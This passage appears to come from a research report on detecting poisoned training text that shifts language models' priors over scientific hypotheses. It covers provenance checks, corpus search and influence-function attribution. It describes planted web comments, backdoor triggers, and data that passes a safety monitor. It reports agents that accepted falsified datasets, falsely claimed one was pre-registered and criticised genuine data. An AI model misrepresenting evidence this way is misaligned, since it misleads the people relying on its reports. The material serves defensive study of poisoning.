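More data might not help. In an example with a bell-shaped prior, Evans and Moshonov show that as data accumulate, the tail probability approaches the prior probability of values at least as far from the centre as the true one. In the lake example, suppose later research identified the right theory with certainty. If that is the oxygen theory, the tail probability under the poisoned prior is 0.45 + 0.045, or about 0.5. Even with perfect evidence for the oxygen theory, the prior would fail the test only if planted text took about 95% of it. If the virus theory were right, the clean prior would fail the test, with a tail probability of 0.01, and the poisoned one would pass.

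These tests are better at revealing that a theory is missing. Box imagines a model that has a posterior of 0.998 among the models considered but is about a thousand times less probable than one nobody has thought of. The first model's predictions may well look wrong when compared with the data. That alone would be reason to run the check for a researcher worried that planted text had crowded a good hypothesis out of the pool.

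### Trying a test on spoiled priors

Zou and Liu ran a similar test on regression coefficients elicited from language models, and they deliberately corrupted some of the priors. Their rule rejects a prior if the language model's coefficients are further from a rough estimate based on the data than that estimate is from zero. When they altered the signs of the coefficients, the share of data samples in which the rule accepted the prior fell from 84% to 6%. When they gave the model the wrong descriptions of the features, the share was at most 2.5%.

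On a dataset about air quality, however, the rule accepted the model's prior every time, although that prior made predictions 17.5% worse than the best conventional method. The rule was lenient because the true coefficients were large. A mixture of the elicited prior and a vague one, weighted by how well each accounts for the data, did better. Across the 40 external tests, its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best available option, compared with at most 13.9% for the accept-or-reject rule. Someone worried about poisoning might therefore do better to limit the influence of any elicited prior than to try to identify the bad ones.

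False alarms are also likely. Priors from language models often disagree with the data even when nobody has poisoned the training text, so a failed test would usually reflect ordinary overconfidence. The eleven models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* gave 95% intervals for quantities such as the prevalence of a disease, and only 9% to 44% of these intervals contained the true value. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that the more informative priors that models suggested were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data, even though the models had been prompted to check their choices.

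### How far could tampering move the conclusion?

*Sensitivity analysis* doesn't try to detect tampering. It shows how much difference tampering could make, by giving the lowest and highest posteriors that contamination of a given size can produce. Berger and Berliner studied this range. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give a formula for it, which they credit to the statistician Peter Huber. Let $s$ be a theory's posterior under the original prior and let $k = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Let $R$ be the theory's data likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood, and $R'$ the same ratio for its best-fitting rival. Then

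$$\text{highest} = \frac{s + kR}{1 + kR}, \qquad \text{lowest} = \frac{s}{1 + kR'}$$

For the lake, starting from the clean prior, the ranges are as follows.

| ε | Oxygen theory | Mine theory | Virus theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 81–91% | 8–18% | 0.5–6% |
| 0.3 | 63–93% | 6–36% | 0.4–18% |
| 0.5 | 45–95% | 5–55% | 0.3–34% |

The mine theory could overtake the oxygen theory once $\varepsilon$ reached 0.45, and the virus theory once it reached 0.64. A researcher could publish these break-even points with the posterior and call the conclusion fragile if a small $\varepsilon$ would overturn it. But the ranges would be just as wide if nobody had tampered with anything, because the researcher chooses $\varepsilon$ rather than estimating it.

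The result also depends heavily on which contaminations the researcher allows. If they include theories invented to fit the existing data, like the one built around twenty experimental results, almost every conclusion is fragile. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) notes that statisticians usually limit the size of the class of contaminations, for instance by allowing only those with a single peak. Hypotheses written in English have no natural order, so a peak means little. It might be more useful to allow only theories that somebody had proposed before the measurements.

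The standard analysis has another drawback here, which is that it adds contamination to a prior that the researcher trusts. A researcher who already holds the poisoned lake prior, with 50.5% on the virus theory, would find that another 0.5 of contamination could lower that theory's posterior from 34% to 14%, still far above the clean value of 0.5%. It would make more sense to subtract. If the prior in hand is $\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\pi_0 + \varepsilon q$, where $q$ is the planted part, the original was

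$$\pi_0 = \frac{\pi - \varepsilon q}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If all the contamination went to the virus theory and $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, the theory's original prior was (0.505 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.01, and removing the planted text returns its posterior to 0.5%. If $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, the corrected posterior could be from 29% to 39%, depending on which theory the text favoured.

A simpler precaution is to print the prior next to the posterior. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, define evidence for a claim as anything that raises its probability. Under the poisoned prior, the summer record lowers the virus theory's probability from 50.5% to 34%, so anyone who saw both numbers would know that the theory's standing came from the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans point out that the theory whose probability rises by the largest factor is the same whatever the prior.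 The precaution wouldn't expose text planted to support the mine theory, because that theory fits the record exactly as well as the oxygen theory does.

### Comparing the priors of different models

A researcher can check a model's prior against the priors of models trained on different text. In the lake example, poisoning raises the prior odds on the virus theory by 6.7 bits. A researcher could look for such a jump by eliciting the odds between the same two theories from several models whose corpora end in different years.

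The models have to answer the same question. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), for example, a model receives a summary of earlier research and a research question, and the researchers separately measure the probability it gives to the text of each of sixteen candidate hypotheses. Since the background is identical, any difference in score comes from the text of the hypothesis. Researchers can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they would have to ask those models for numbers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) does this for travel destinations and examines whether the answers are reproducible, not whether they are accurate. Reproducibility also matters more than accuracy here, because even a biased prior can serve as a baseline if it stays the same.

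Evidence is mixed on whether elicited priors stay the same when a prompt is rephrased or reordered. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, paraphrasing a scenario kept the estimates within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases in two sets of tests, but moving the evidence to the front did so in only 70.8% and 81.3%. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports much less consistency for causal statements, with an average correlation below 0.2 between the probabilities given to different paraphrases for all but one of the models tested. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from a fixed set of results. Two similar prompts sometimes produced lists with hardly any genes in common, even when each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. Repeating one prompt can therefore make a prior look much more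 stable than it is, so a comparison of priors needs many paraphrases, with the evidence in the same order in each.

Models also differ in ability. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found a typical error of about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A comparison between two such models would show many jumps that planted text did not cause.

To learn how large a jump is normal, the researcher could measure the change between the same two models on many other pairs of hypotheses. If these changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 bits, which is only a guess, a change of 6.7 bits would be 2.2 standard deviations, and about 26 of every 1,000 untouched pairs would change by at least that much. The 0.9 bits that the experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest would be undetectable in any single pair. If better elicitation cut the standard deviation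 to 1 bit, a jump of 6.7 bits would be easy to detect, but 0.9 bits would still be within normal variation.

Zou and Liu found strong agreement between models, which could make this comparison more sensitive because errors that two models share cancel when one prior is subtracted from the other. If both models' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95, their difference has about a third of that spread. However, Zou and Liu measured regression coefficients and did not test the correlation between leading models.

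But a planted claim also cancels if both models have learned it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) describes a harmless shared bias. Every model tested favoured heads when asked for a coin flip in 50 different ways, so comparing those models would not have revealed the bias. Developers who use the same Common Crawl archives would collect the same planted text. Comparing models from before and after a suspected campaign is therefore more promising than comparing models of the same age from different companies. Even so, a campaign that added one bit with each new release would never produce a conspicuous jump, and an older model has no useful prior for a mechanism first named last year.

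Real discoveries also move priors. If biologists isolate a virus from the dead fish, a model trained on their paper should give the virus theory better odds than its predecessor did. To allow for this, a researcher can put the new papers in the older model's prompt and ask again. If its odds rise by 6 of the 6.7 bits, the papers account for most of the jump. If they rise by only one bit, the rest needs another explanation, and the researcher would have to look for the documents responsible. This test probably errs towards attributing too much of a jump to real discoveries, since Igoe and colleagues found that models tend to react too strongly to new results in a prompt. The result also depends on which papers the researcher supplies. If one of them was planted, it will shift the older model's odds too, and the jump will look like the result of a genuine discovery.

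## Provenance checks: what source records can reveal

A jump in a model's prior odds could come from a discovery or a poisoning campaign. Telling them apart requires examining the documents added to the corpus between the older model and the newer one, along with their *provenance* (where each document came from, who wrote it, when it appeared and how it changed). Language models usually train without this information, but developers can store it alongside the text.

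### What a record would hold

A useful record would include the page's address, its publisher and any named author. It would also include the date an independent archive first saved the page and a hash of each saved version, and show whether the passage came from the page itself or from a comment on it. For a scientific article, it would add the journal, the works cited and any retraction.

Dates matter most for theories built around known results. A prior learned only from text older than the results cannot include such a theory and avoids counting the results twice. But a website's owner can put any date on a page. A copy in an independent archive is better evidence because it proves the text existed by the day it was archived. An article dated 2019 that no archive saved before 2026 would be suspicious, although crawlers can miss legitimate pages for years.

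A record can also show that many documents share an origin. In the lake example, 100 planted passages raised the virus theory's share of the text on the fish deaths to 101 of 200 passages. If the developer learned that one organiser had written all 100 and counted them as one, the share would fall to 2 of 101, or about 2%.

The same rule would have to apply to honest text, which also contains repetition. Suppose the 90 passages about oxygen come from only 15 independent sources, while the nine about the mine come from nine. Counting sources instead of passages gives the virus theory 2 of 26, about 8%, and the oxygen theory 15 of 26, or 58%. This removes most of the advantage gained from planted text, but also much of the oxygen theory's lead. Whether that is fair depends on whether the people who repeated the oxygen theory had checked it themselves.

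Scientist AI would weigh reports as evidence instead of counting them, and source records could help it do so. If $c$ is the probability of a poisoning campaign, suspect texts can multiply the odds on a claim by at most $1/c$, so records that raise $c$ lower this limit. For example, if records show that all the texts come from websites registered in the same week, and this raises $c$ from 1% to 50%, the limit falls from 100 to 2.

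### Copies, crawls and comments

Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so developers can use hashes to find exact copies across millions of sites with little computation. This works only if they hash the right unit of text. Graf and colleagues' simulation included a filter that removes duplicate documents, but it didn't change how many planted comments survived, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Hashing each comment separately would catch the repeats, but an attacker could avoid a match by changing one comma.

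Graf and colleagues propose three other checks, which they have not tested. Developers could separate comments from the rest of the page when extracting the text, then discard them or filter them more strictly. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier.

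Discarding comments would block the route behind the 0.13% inclusion estimate, but it would also remove genuine discussion, some of it by experts. Contextualization would avoid that loss by keeping each comment and presenting it as its author's claim. Giving less weight to whole pages seems cruder, because it would also reduce the weight of accurate articles that have open comment sections.

New comments appear on legitimate pages all the time, so comparing crawls one page at a time would produce many false alarms. Looking for patterns across many pages would be more informative. If comments about the same obscure protein appeared on thousands of unrelated sites between two crawls, there would be few innocent explanations. A researcher who had already found a jump in the prior between two models would know which crawls to compare.

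Website software could block some planted comments before crawlers collect them. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so a few changes to WordPress, such as limiting how fast people can post, could protect a large part of the web.

None of these checks on comments would affect someone who publishes articles on their own site.

### Journals and retractions

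Scientific articles have better records than web pages because journals and databases publish retractions. But someone has to consult those records, because a language model is a poor substitute for them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models stated that the article had not been retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

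Working from titles and abstracts, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. An answer of "retracted" should therefore multiply the odds that an article has been retracted by well over 100, so it is worth following up. An answer of "not retracted" lowers those odds by less than a fifth. The models would probably have even more trouble recognising less prominent retractions.

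A developer who finds a retracted article in a corpus can remove it or attach the retraction notice. Removing it seems safer, given what Mayne and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false. But this check can find only articles that a journal has already retracted, and the main bixonimania preprint stayed online for 23 months. Citation records might have helped sooner in that case by linking the journal article to the hoaxer's preprint.

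### Searching a corpus for the text behind an answer

A researcher can search an open corpus directly. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that finds passages of a language model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. They built it for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the corpus. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

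Scanning that much text directly would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To trace an answer, the program takes the text from each word of the answer onwards and finds where it would fall in the list. The corpus passage that shares the longest opening with that text must be one of the two entries next to that place. The program finds the place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries, and it can run the searches for all the words at once.

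The tool then keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for a 458-token answer. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average. For most web documents, the user can see the original page's address, where a provenance check would begin.

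Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and is not evidence that the answer is true. In a poisoned corpus, ten documents that repeat a claim can look like confirmation even if one person planted them all. Some later work is less careful about causes. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) uses OLMoTrace to link unsafe answers to sources such as amateur chemistry forums and treats the matches as proof that the model had memorised the text. Memorisation is plausible for a long and unusual passage, but much less so for a common phrase.

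Word-for-word matching also works badly on reworded text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with a short biography of Celine Dion, in which even one sentence about the Eurovision Song Contest breaks into two matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but above 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each changed name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. A poisoning campaign that varied its wording, as the documents in the most effective belief experiments did, would be hard to trace for the same reason.

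A prior may also leave no distinctive words to trace. AutoDiscovery asks a model whether a hypothesis is true, and the word "true" occurs throughout the corpus. *DebugLM* (2026) shows that short answers can make a search by shared words fail. It tested whether such a search could identify which of five datasets had taught a model a given answer. The search succeeded on over 96% of answers from two of the datasets, but on none from WMDP, where the answers are very short. Finding a planted document would be harder than picking the right dataset out of five. *DebugLM* also trains models to name the dataset behind an answer, but a label that meant only "web pages" would not help much with a planted claim.

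A researcher investigating a prior would do better to search the corpus for the hypothesis than for the model's answer. The index behind OLMoTrace can count how often a phrase occurs and retrieve the documents that contain it. The researcher could search for many wordings of the virus theory and its rivals, then use the counts to roughly estimate each theory's share of the text. Sorting the documents by date and website could show whether support for one theory arrived suddenly or came from a few sites. Nobody seems to have done this for a disputed scientific hypothesis, although the tool and an open corpus already exist.

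### An audit that worked on falsified datasets

The best-tested provenance audit so far comes from Gyevnár and colleagues, who studied falsified datasets rather than planted text. They gave research requests to three AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five topics included hiring discrimination, the safety of self-driving cars and the effect of immigration on fertility rates. For each topic, one researcher altered a real dataset and wrote a misleading description to go with it. Another researcher wrote the requests separately, without mentioning any dataset. The team kept the falsified data in private storage that looked public to the agents, so nobody else could find it.

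Each topic had two falsified versions of the dataset, one that contradicted the genuine finding and one that exaggerated it. Each request had three wordings and was repeated five times, for a total of 450 runs. The agents downloaded the falsified dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the final report presented false findings without any caveat, which the researchers call full success for the attack. Another 9.78% were partial successes. The contradicting and exaggerating versions worked about equally well.

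The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and they usually attributed it to honest error. Some made the data look more trustworthy than it was. One stated that a falsified study had been pre-registered, and others criticised the genuine dataset's methods while accepting the false one. When requests were more critical, the share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.33% to 26.67%, largely because the agents retrieved or used the false dataset less often; they did not become reliably better at recognising it as false.

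Gyevnár and colleagues ran another 450 trials to test two defences. In a third of them, the agent's instructions described it as a rigorous and critical scientist. In another third, the agent had the same instructions and also carried out a five-part audit. It looked for credible papers that used the dataset, checked signs of popularity such as downloads, looked for statistical anomalies, compared the dataset with others on the same topic, and considered whether someone had deliberately manipulated it.

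| Share of runs in which | No defence | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent used the falsified data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| the attack fully or partly succeeded | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| the agent flagged the data | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

Full success fell to 16.67% with the persona and to zero with the audit. That is impressive for written instructions that anyone can add to an agent. The attack might still succeed occasionally, since even with a true success rate of 2%, about one in twenty experiments of 150 runs would produce no successes. The audit also advised against using genuine datasets in three cases, which Gyevnár and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 2%.

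Detection under the audit also rose by 18.67 points, to 96%, when a dataset counted as suspect if any one of the three agents flagged it. The agents tended to miss different things, whereas the models Zou and Liu studied made nearly the same errors in their elicited priors, and consulting several of them gained little.

Comparison with other datasets best predicted whether an agent would rate the falsified data as high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. Searches for papers and signs of popularity were weaker predictors. Gyevnár and colleagues call this a provenance audit, but the two most informative parts examined the numbers rather than their origin. The analysis measures how much each part influenced the agent's own rating, but it can't show how well any part would work alone.

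### Why the audit may not protect a prior

These experiments falsified observations that an agent found while working, under the explicit assumption that nobody had poisoned the model's training data. A claim planted in that data distorts the model's learned prior instead, so the audit's success doesn't necessarily extend to it.

An agent can inspect a downloaded dataset before relying on it, but a model's prior is already in its parameters and comes with no file to inspect. To protect the prior, someone would have to audit the documents before training. At one cent per document, auditing a corpus of 3.2 billion documents would cost $32 million. Auditing only the documents that a search finds for a few disputed hypotheses would cost far less, but the developer would have to know in advance which hypotheses to search for.

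The strongest parts of the audit have no close equivalent for claims made in text. A false dataset on traffic stops conflicts with genuine records, but a planted theory about why fish die may agree with every existing measurement. Text also has no averages or impossible values to check, although bursts of similar documents might serve as a kind of anomaly. The remaining checks search for credible papers and popularity, which are the easiest evidence to fake.

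A poisoned model might also audit data poorly. If its training had led it to expect what a false dataset contained, it might pass that dataset and flag the genuine one. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that an agent's expectations already affect the result, since full success ranged from 35.56% on self-driving cars to 68.89% on generative AI and motivation, a newer question on which the agents may have had weaker expectations. Someone who planted a theory and then supplied false data in its favour would raise both the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

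Researchers could test fairly simply and directly how provenance checks affect a model's prior. They could plant a known number of passages in an open corpus, have one agent remove suspicious documents using the text alone and another using the text and the source records, and train a small model on each filtered corpus. The difference between the two models' priors would measure how much the records had helped.

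### Closed corpora and honest-looking sources

Outsiders cannot run most of these checks on the leading commercial models, because the companies keep their corpora private. Outsiders can search public crawls instead, which may show that a poisoning campaign took place but not whether its documents got through a company's filters. A company could search its own corpus with OLMoTrace, which works for any model whose provider has the full training data, and publish the counts and dates of matching documents without releasing their text.

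Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open corpora publish both their sources and their filtering tools, so an attacker can test documents against the filters beforehand. The same openness lets independent researchers look for planted text, while a company that discloses neither has to find it without their help.

Screening documents for harmful content cannot replace provenance checks. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a monitor and still make a model behave badly. A false scientific claim might be even harder to screen out, because the claim that a virus killed fish looks no more harmful than the claim that a lack of oxygen killed them.

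Attackers can forge some parts of a record. Three of the four platforms that Gyevnár and colleagues used include the owner's own downloads in a dataset's download count, and attackers can use fake accounts to add approval. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties issue certificates confirming that a dataset is real. For a written claim, a certificate could confirm who published it and when. This would make it harder to invent a hundred independent authors, but it would not establish that the claim is true.

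A record can also be entirely accurate and still mislead. In the older kind of corporate fraud that Gyevnár and colleagues describe, a company designs or funds a study, professional writers draft the article, and academics with real credentials sign it. The journal, authors and date would pass a check, and the record would omit only the company's role. Historians know about the tobacco industry's use of research to create doubt partly from a 1969 internal company document, which no search of the published articles would have found.

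## Data attribution: tracing a changed prior to training documents

Searching a corpus for the words of a theory finds documents that mention it, but some of these may have had no effect on the model, and documents that never mention the theory may have had a large one. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training document contributed to a given model output. Here the output is the model's log prior odds between two written hypotheses, in bits:

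$$f(\theta) = \log_2 p_\theta(h_1) - \log_2 p_\theta(h_2)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the odds on the virus theory jump from one model to the next, the auditor wants to know which documents raised $f$.

### What retraining would show

The reference measure of a document's influence on $f$ is how far $f$ falls when the model is retrained without that document. Testing all 365 million passages in C4, a web corpus of moderate size, would take one training run per passage, which is infeasible, and random variation between runs would hide the effect of almost any single passage.

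In the frequency model from the training experiments, the poisoned lake corpus has 101 passages that blame the virus, 100 of them planted, and 90 that blame a lack of oxygen. Removing one planted passage changes the odds from 101:90 to 100:90, which is 0.014 bits. Removing all 100 changes them to 1:90, which is 6.7 bits. But the hundred separate effects add up to only 1.4 bits, because each passage matters little while the other 99 are still there. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that summed document scores do not equal the effect of the group.

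Retraining without a whole source is much more practical, since it takes only a few runs per suspected source. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did something similar with facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact it had learned, and trained a second model on the rest. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the second still got about 400 of those right, though some of these may be lucky guesses from a list of answers. A model may therefore still learn a claim from related text after the explicit statements of it are removed.

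### The influence-function estimate

*Influence functions* come from robust statistics and estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over $N$ documents, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$, where $L(z, \theta)$ is the negative log of the text probability of document $z$. At the minimum, the gradient $\nabla J$ (the slope of the loss in every parameter) is zero. If one document $z$ gets a small extra weight $w$, the minimum moves to a new place $\theta_w$, where

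$$\nabla J(\theta_w) + w\,\nabla L(z, \theta_w) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $w$ at $w = 0$ shows how fast the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = -(\nabla^2 J)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The chain rule then gives the rate at which $f$ changes:

$$\frac{df}{dw} = -\nabla f^{\top}\,(\nabla^2 J)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Adding a second copy of $z$ corresponds to $w = 1/N$ and removing $z$ to $w = -1/N$.

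In this formula, $-\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the parameters. The matrix $\nabla^2 J$, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves sharply, since moving the parameters that way would worsen the model's predictions of other documents. $\nabla f$ is the direction that raises the log odds fastest. A document therefore scores high if its rescaled push points towards higher odds.

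For the log prior odds, $\nabla f$ is the gradient for $h_1$ minus the gradient for $h_2$, so a document's score is its influence on the first hypothesis minus its influence on the second. A general article about dying fish makes both sentences more probable and scores close to zero. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length, then calculate this difference for pairs of sentences and call it the *influence contrast*. A system like AutoDiscovery needs a different $f$ that compares the answers "true" and "false" to a question, and this could produce a different ranking of documents.

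The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but language models usually stop well short of one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and added a small constant to make it invertible. The modified formula estimates how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment, which can differ from the result of retraining. They expected it to miss any large reorganisation during training.

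### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model has 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. Grosse and colleagues use a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC stores about three million numbers instead of a trillion. In their tests, it was about as accurate as the standard method and far faster.

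The gradients of the documents themselves must also be calculated. For a whole corpus, this takes as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every question. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only part of the corpus. For some questions, they took the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This filter could exclude documents that make the same point in other words. For other questions, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and shared the gradient calculations among many questions.

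*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of all of C4 for passages that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. The method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it. The index is 87 terabytes, but the developer has to build it only once, and each new question requires only a comparison with the stored numbers. This would suit an auditor who wants to check hundreds of pairs of hypotheses.

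Some methods need less compute because they ignore the Hessian and rank documents by how closely their gradients match the gradient of the output. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, also use only the last four blocks of the network, which let them process 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. TracIn, an older method, adds up the gradient matches at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so it can detect effects that are no longer visible when training ends.

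*MAGIC* (2025), one of the more compute-intensive methods, differentiates through the entire training run to get the exact rate at which $f$ changes with each document's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes *MAGIC*'s predictions of the effect of removing data as near-perfect. Each choice of $f$ requires a forward and a backward pass through all of training. That is too much computation for thousands of choices on a large model, but an auditor testing one pair of hypotheses on a small model needs to do it only once. The prediction is still a linear extrapolation, so in the lake example it would put the effect of removing all 100 planted passages at 1.4 bits instead of 6.7.

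### Influential documents and relevant documents

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 simple facts. For 51.5% of them, at least one of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. The figure was 84.5% for BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the fact by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

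The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's prediction. Some influential passages only make a name or a type of answer more familiar. For the prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was the biography of a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. An audit of the virus theory might likewise turn up honest articles about viruses in fish farms. Those articles would have raised the odds the model gives the theory, but they would not help auditors find a poisoning campaign.

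Sindlinger and colleagues checked the rankings against facts that the model must have learned from particular sentences, because the retrained model could no longer reproduce them. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact for a model trained on a general corpus, and 26% for the Wikipedia model. That is far better than chance, since each search covered five million other sentences, but an auditor who blamed every sentence in the top ten would be wrong about most of them. With one of the better methods, about two thirds of the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact.

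A poisoning campaign would also repeat its claim, which makes attribution less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that had the same form as the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

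They traced the problem to two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few carry the claim. Second, the usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a model predicts the key word of a planted claim with 99% confidence, that word's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor, so poisoned documents are hardest to trace when the poisoning has worked best. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

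The first of these changes also helped on an existing set of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much it had forgotten. At the largest number of removals, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. BM25 did well on the invented facts without either change, but those facts contained unique names that a keyword search finds easily, and a disputed theory about a lake may have no such name.

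### Finding poisoned examples

Studies of poisoned data have mostly looked for backdoors in fine-tuning sets, and their results depend heavily on the choice of $f$. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, some of them poisoned so that a trigger led to a wrong answer in certain contexts. Other examples contained the trigger but kept the right answer, and a good method should not flag these. The table shows how well TracIn ranked the poisoned examples, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.1.

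| Quantity traced | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.10 |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 |
| Lead of the wrong answer over its strongest rival | 0.78 |
| Raw score of the wrong answer | 0.87 |

With the last choice, 95% of the top-ranked 5% of examples were poisoned, and the method flagged only 0.1% of the harmless examples with triggers. Removing the top-ranked 10% and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. These results are fairly encouraging because the lead over the strongest rival is the closest of the four to log prior odds.

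But three other gradient methods scored at most 0.22, whatever they traced. TracIn may have done better because it uses checkpoints from earlier in training, before the model had fully learned the poisoned answers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that gradient methods also did badly at finding backdoor examples that made up 5% of a fine-tuning set, while a method based on the model's internal representations found them with almost 100% precision. All these attacks had a trigger, which gives the poisoned examples something in common. Nobody seems to have tested attribution on belief manipulation in a pretraining corpus. Graf and colleagues could do it with the models they already trained, since they know which passages they planted.

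False alarms are a bigger problem in a web corpus than in a small dataset. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure computer code, and tried to identify the training examples responsible. Their method scored an insecure example above a secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other. Suppose an auditor used a method that matched the 86.5% result to search a million documents, 250 of them planted. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest documents would catch about 55 planted documents along with 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged document in 180 would be planted.

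Some researchers doubt that the estimates are useful. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. The better results of Yu and colleagues suggest that some of these problems can be fixed, but a ranking of documents is weak evidence without any retraining to check it.

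### What a ranking can miss

The formula needs $h_1$ and $h_2$, so an auditor must already suspect a particular pair of hypotheses. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) avoids this requirement for models that summarise documents. It measures each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, on the assumption that poisoned examples will stand out. The calculation takes under an hour on one GPU for models with 400 million parameters. The assumption is reasonable when the poison contradicts the clean data, as when a positive review gets a negative summary. A planted theory that fits the clean documents as well as its rival does would probably not stand out.

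Even with the right pair, there may be no obvious source. In a 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question, but 1% of a large corpus is still millions of sequences. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no single sequence would raise the log probability of any of the eight outputs they plotted by more than about 1.4 bits, and influences above a tenth of that were rare.

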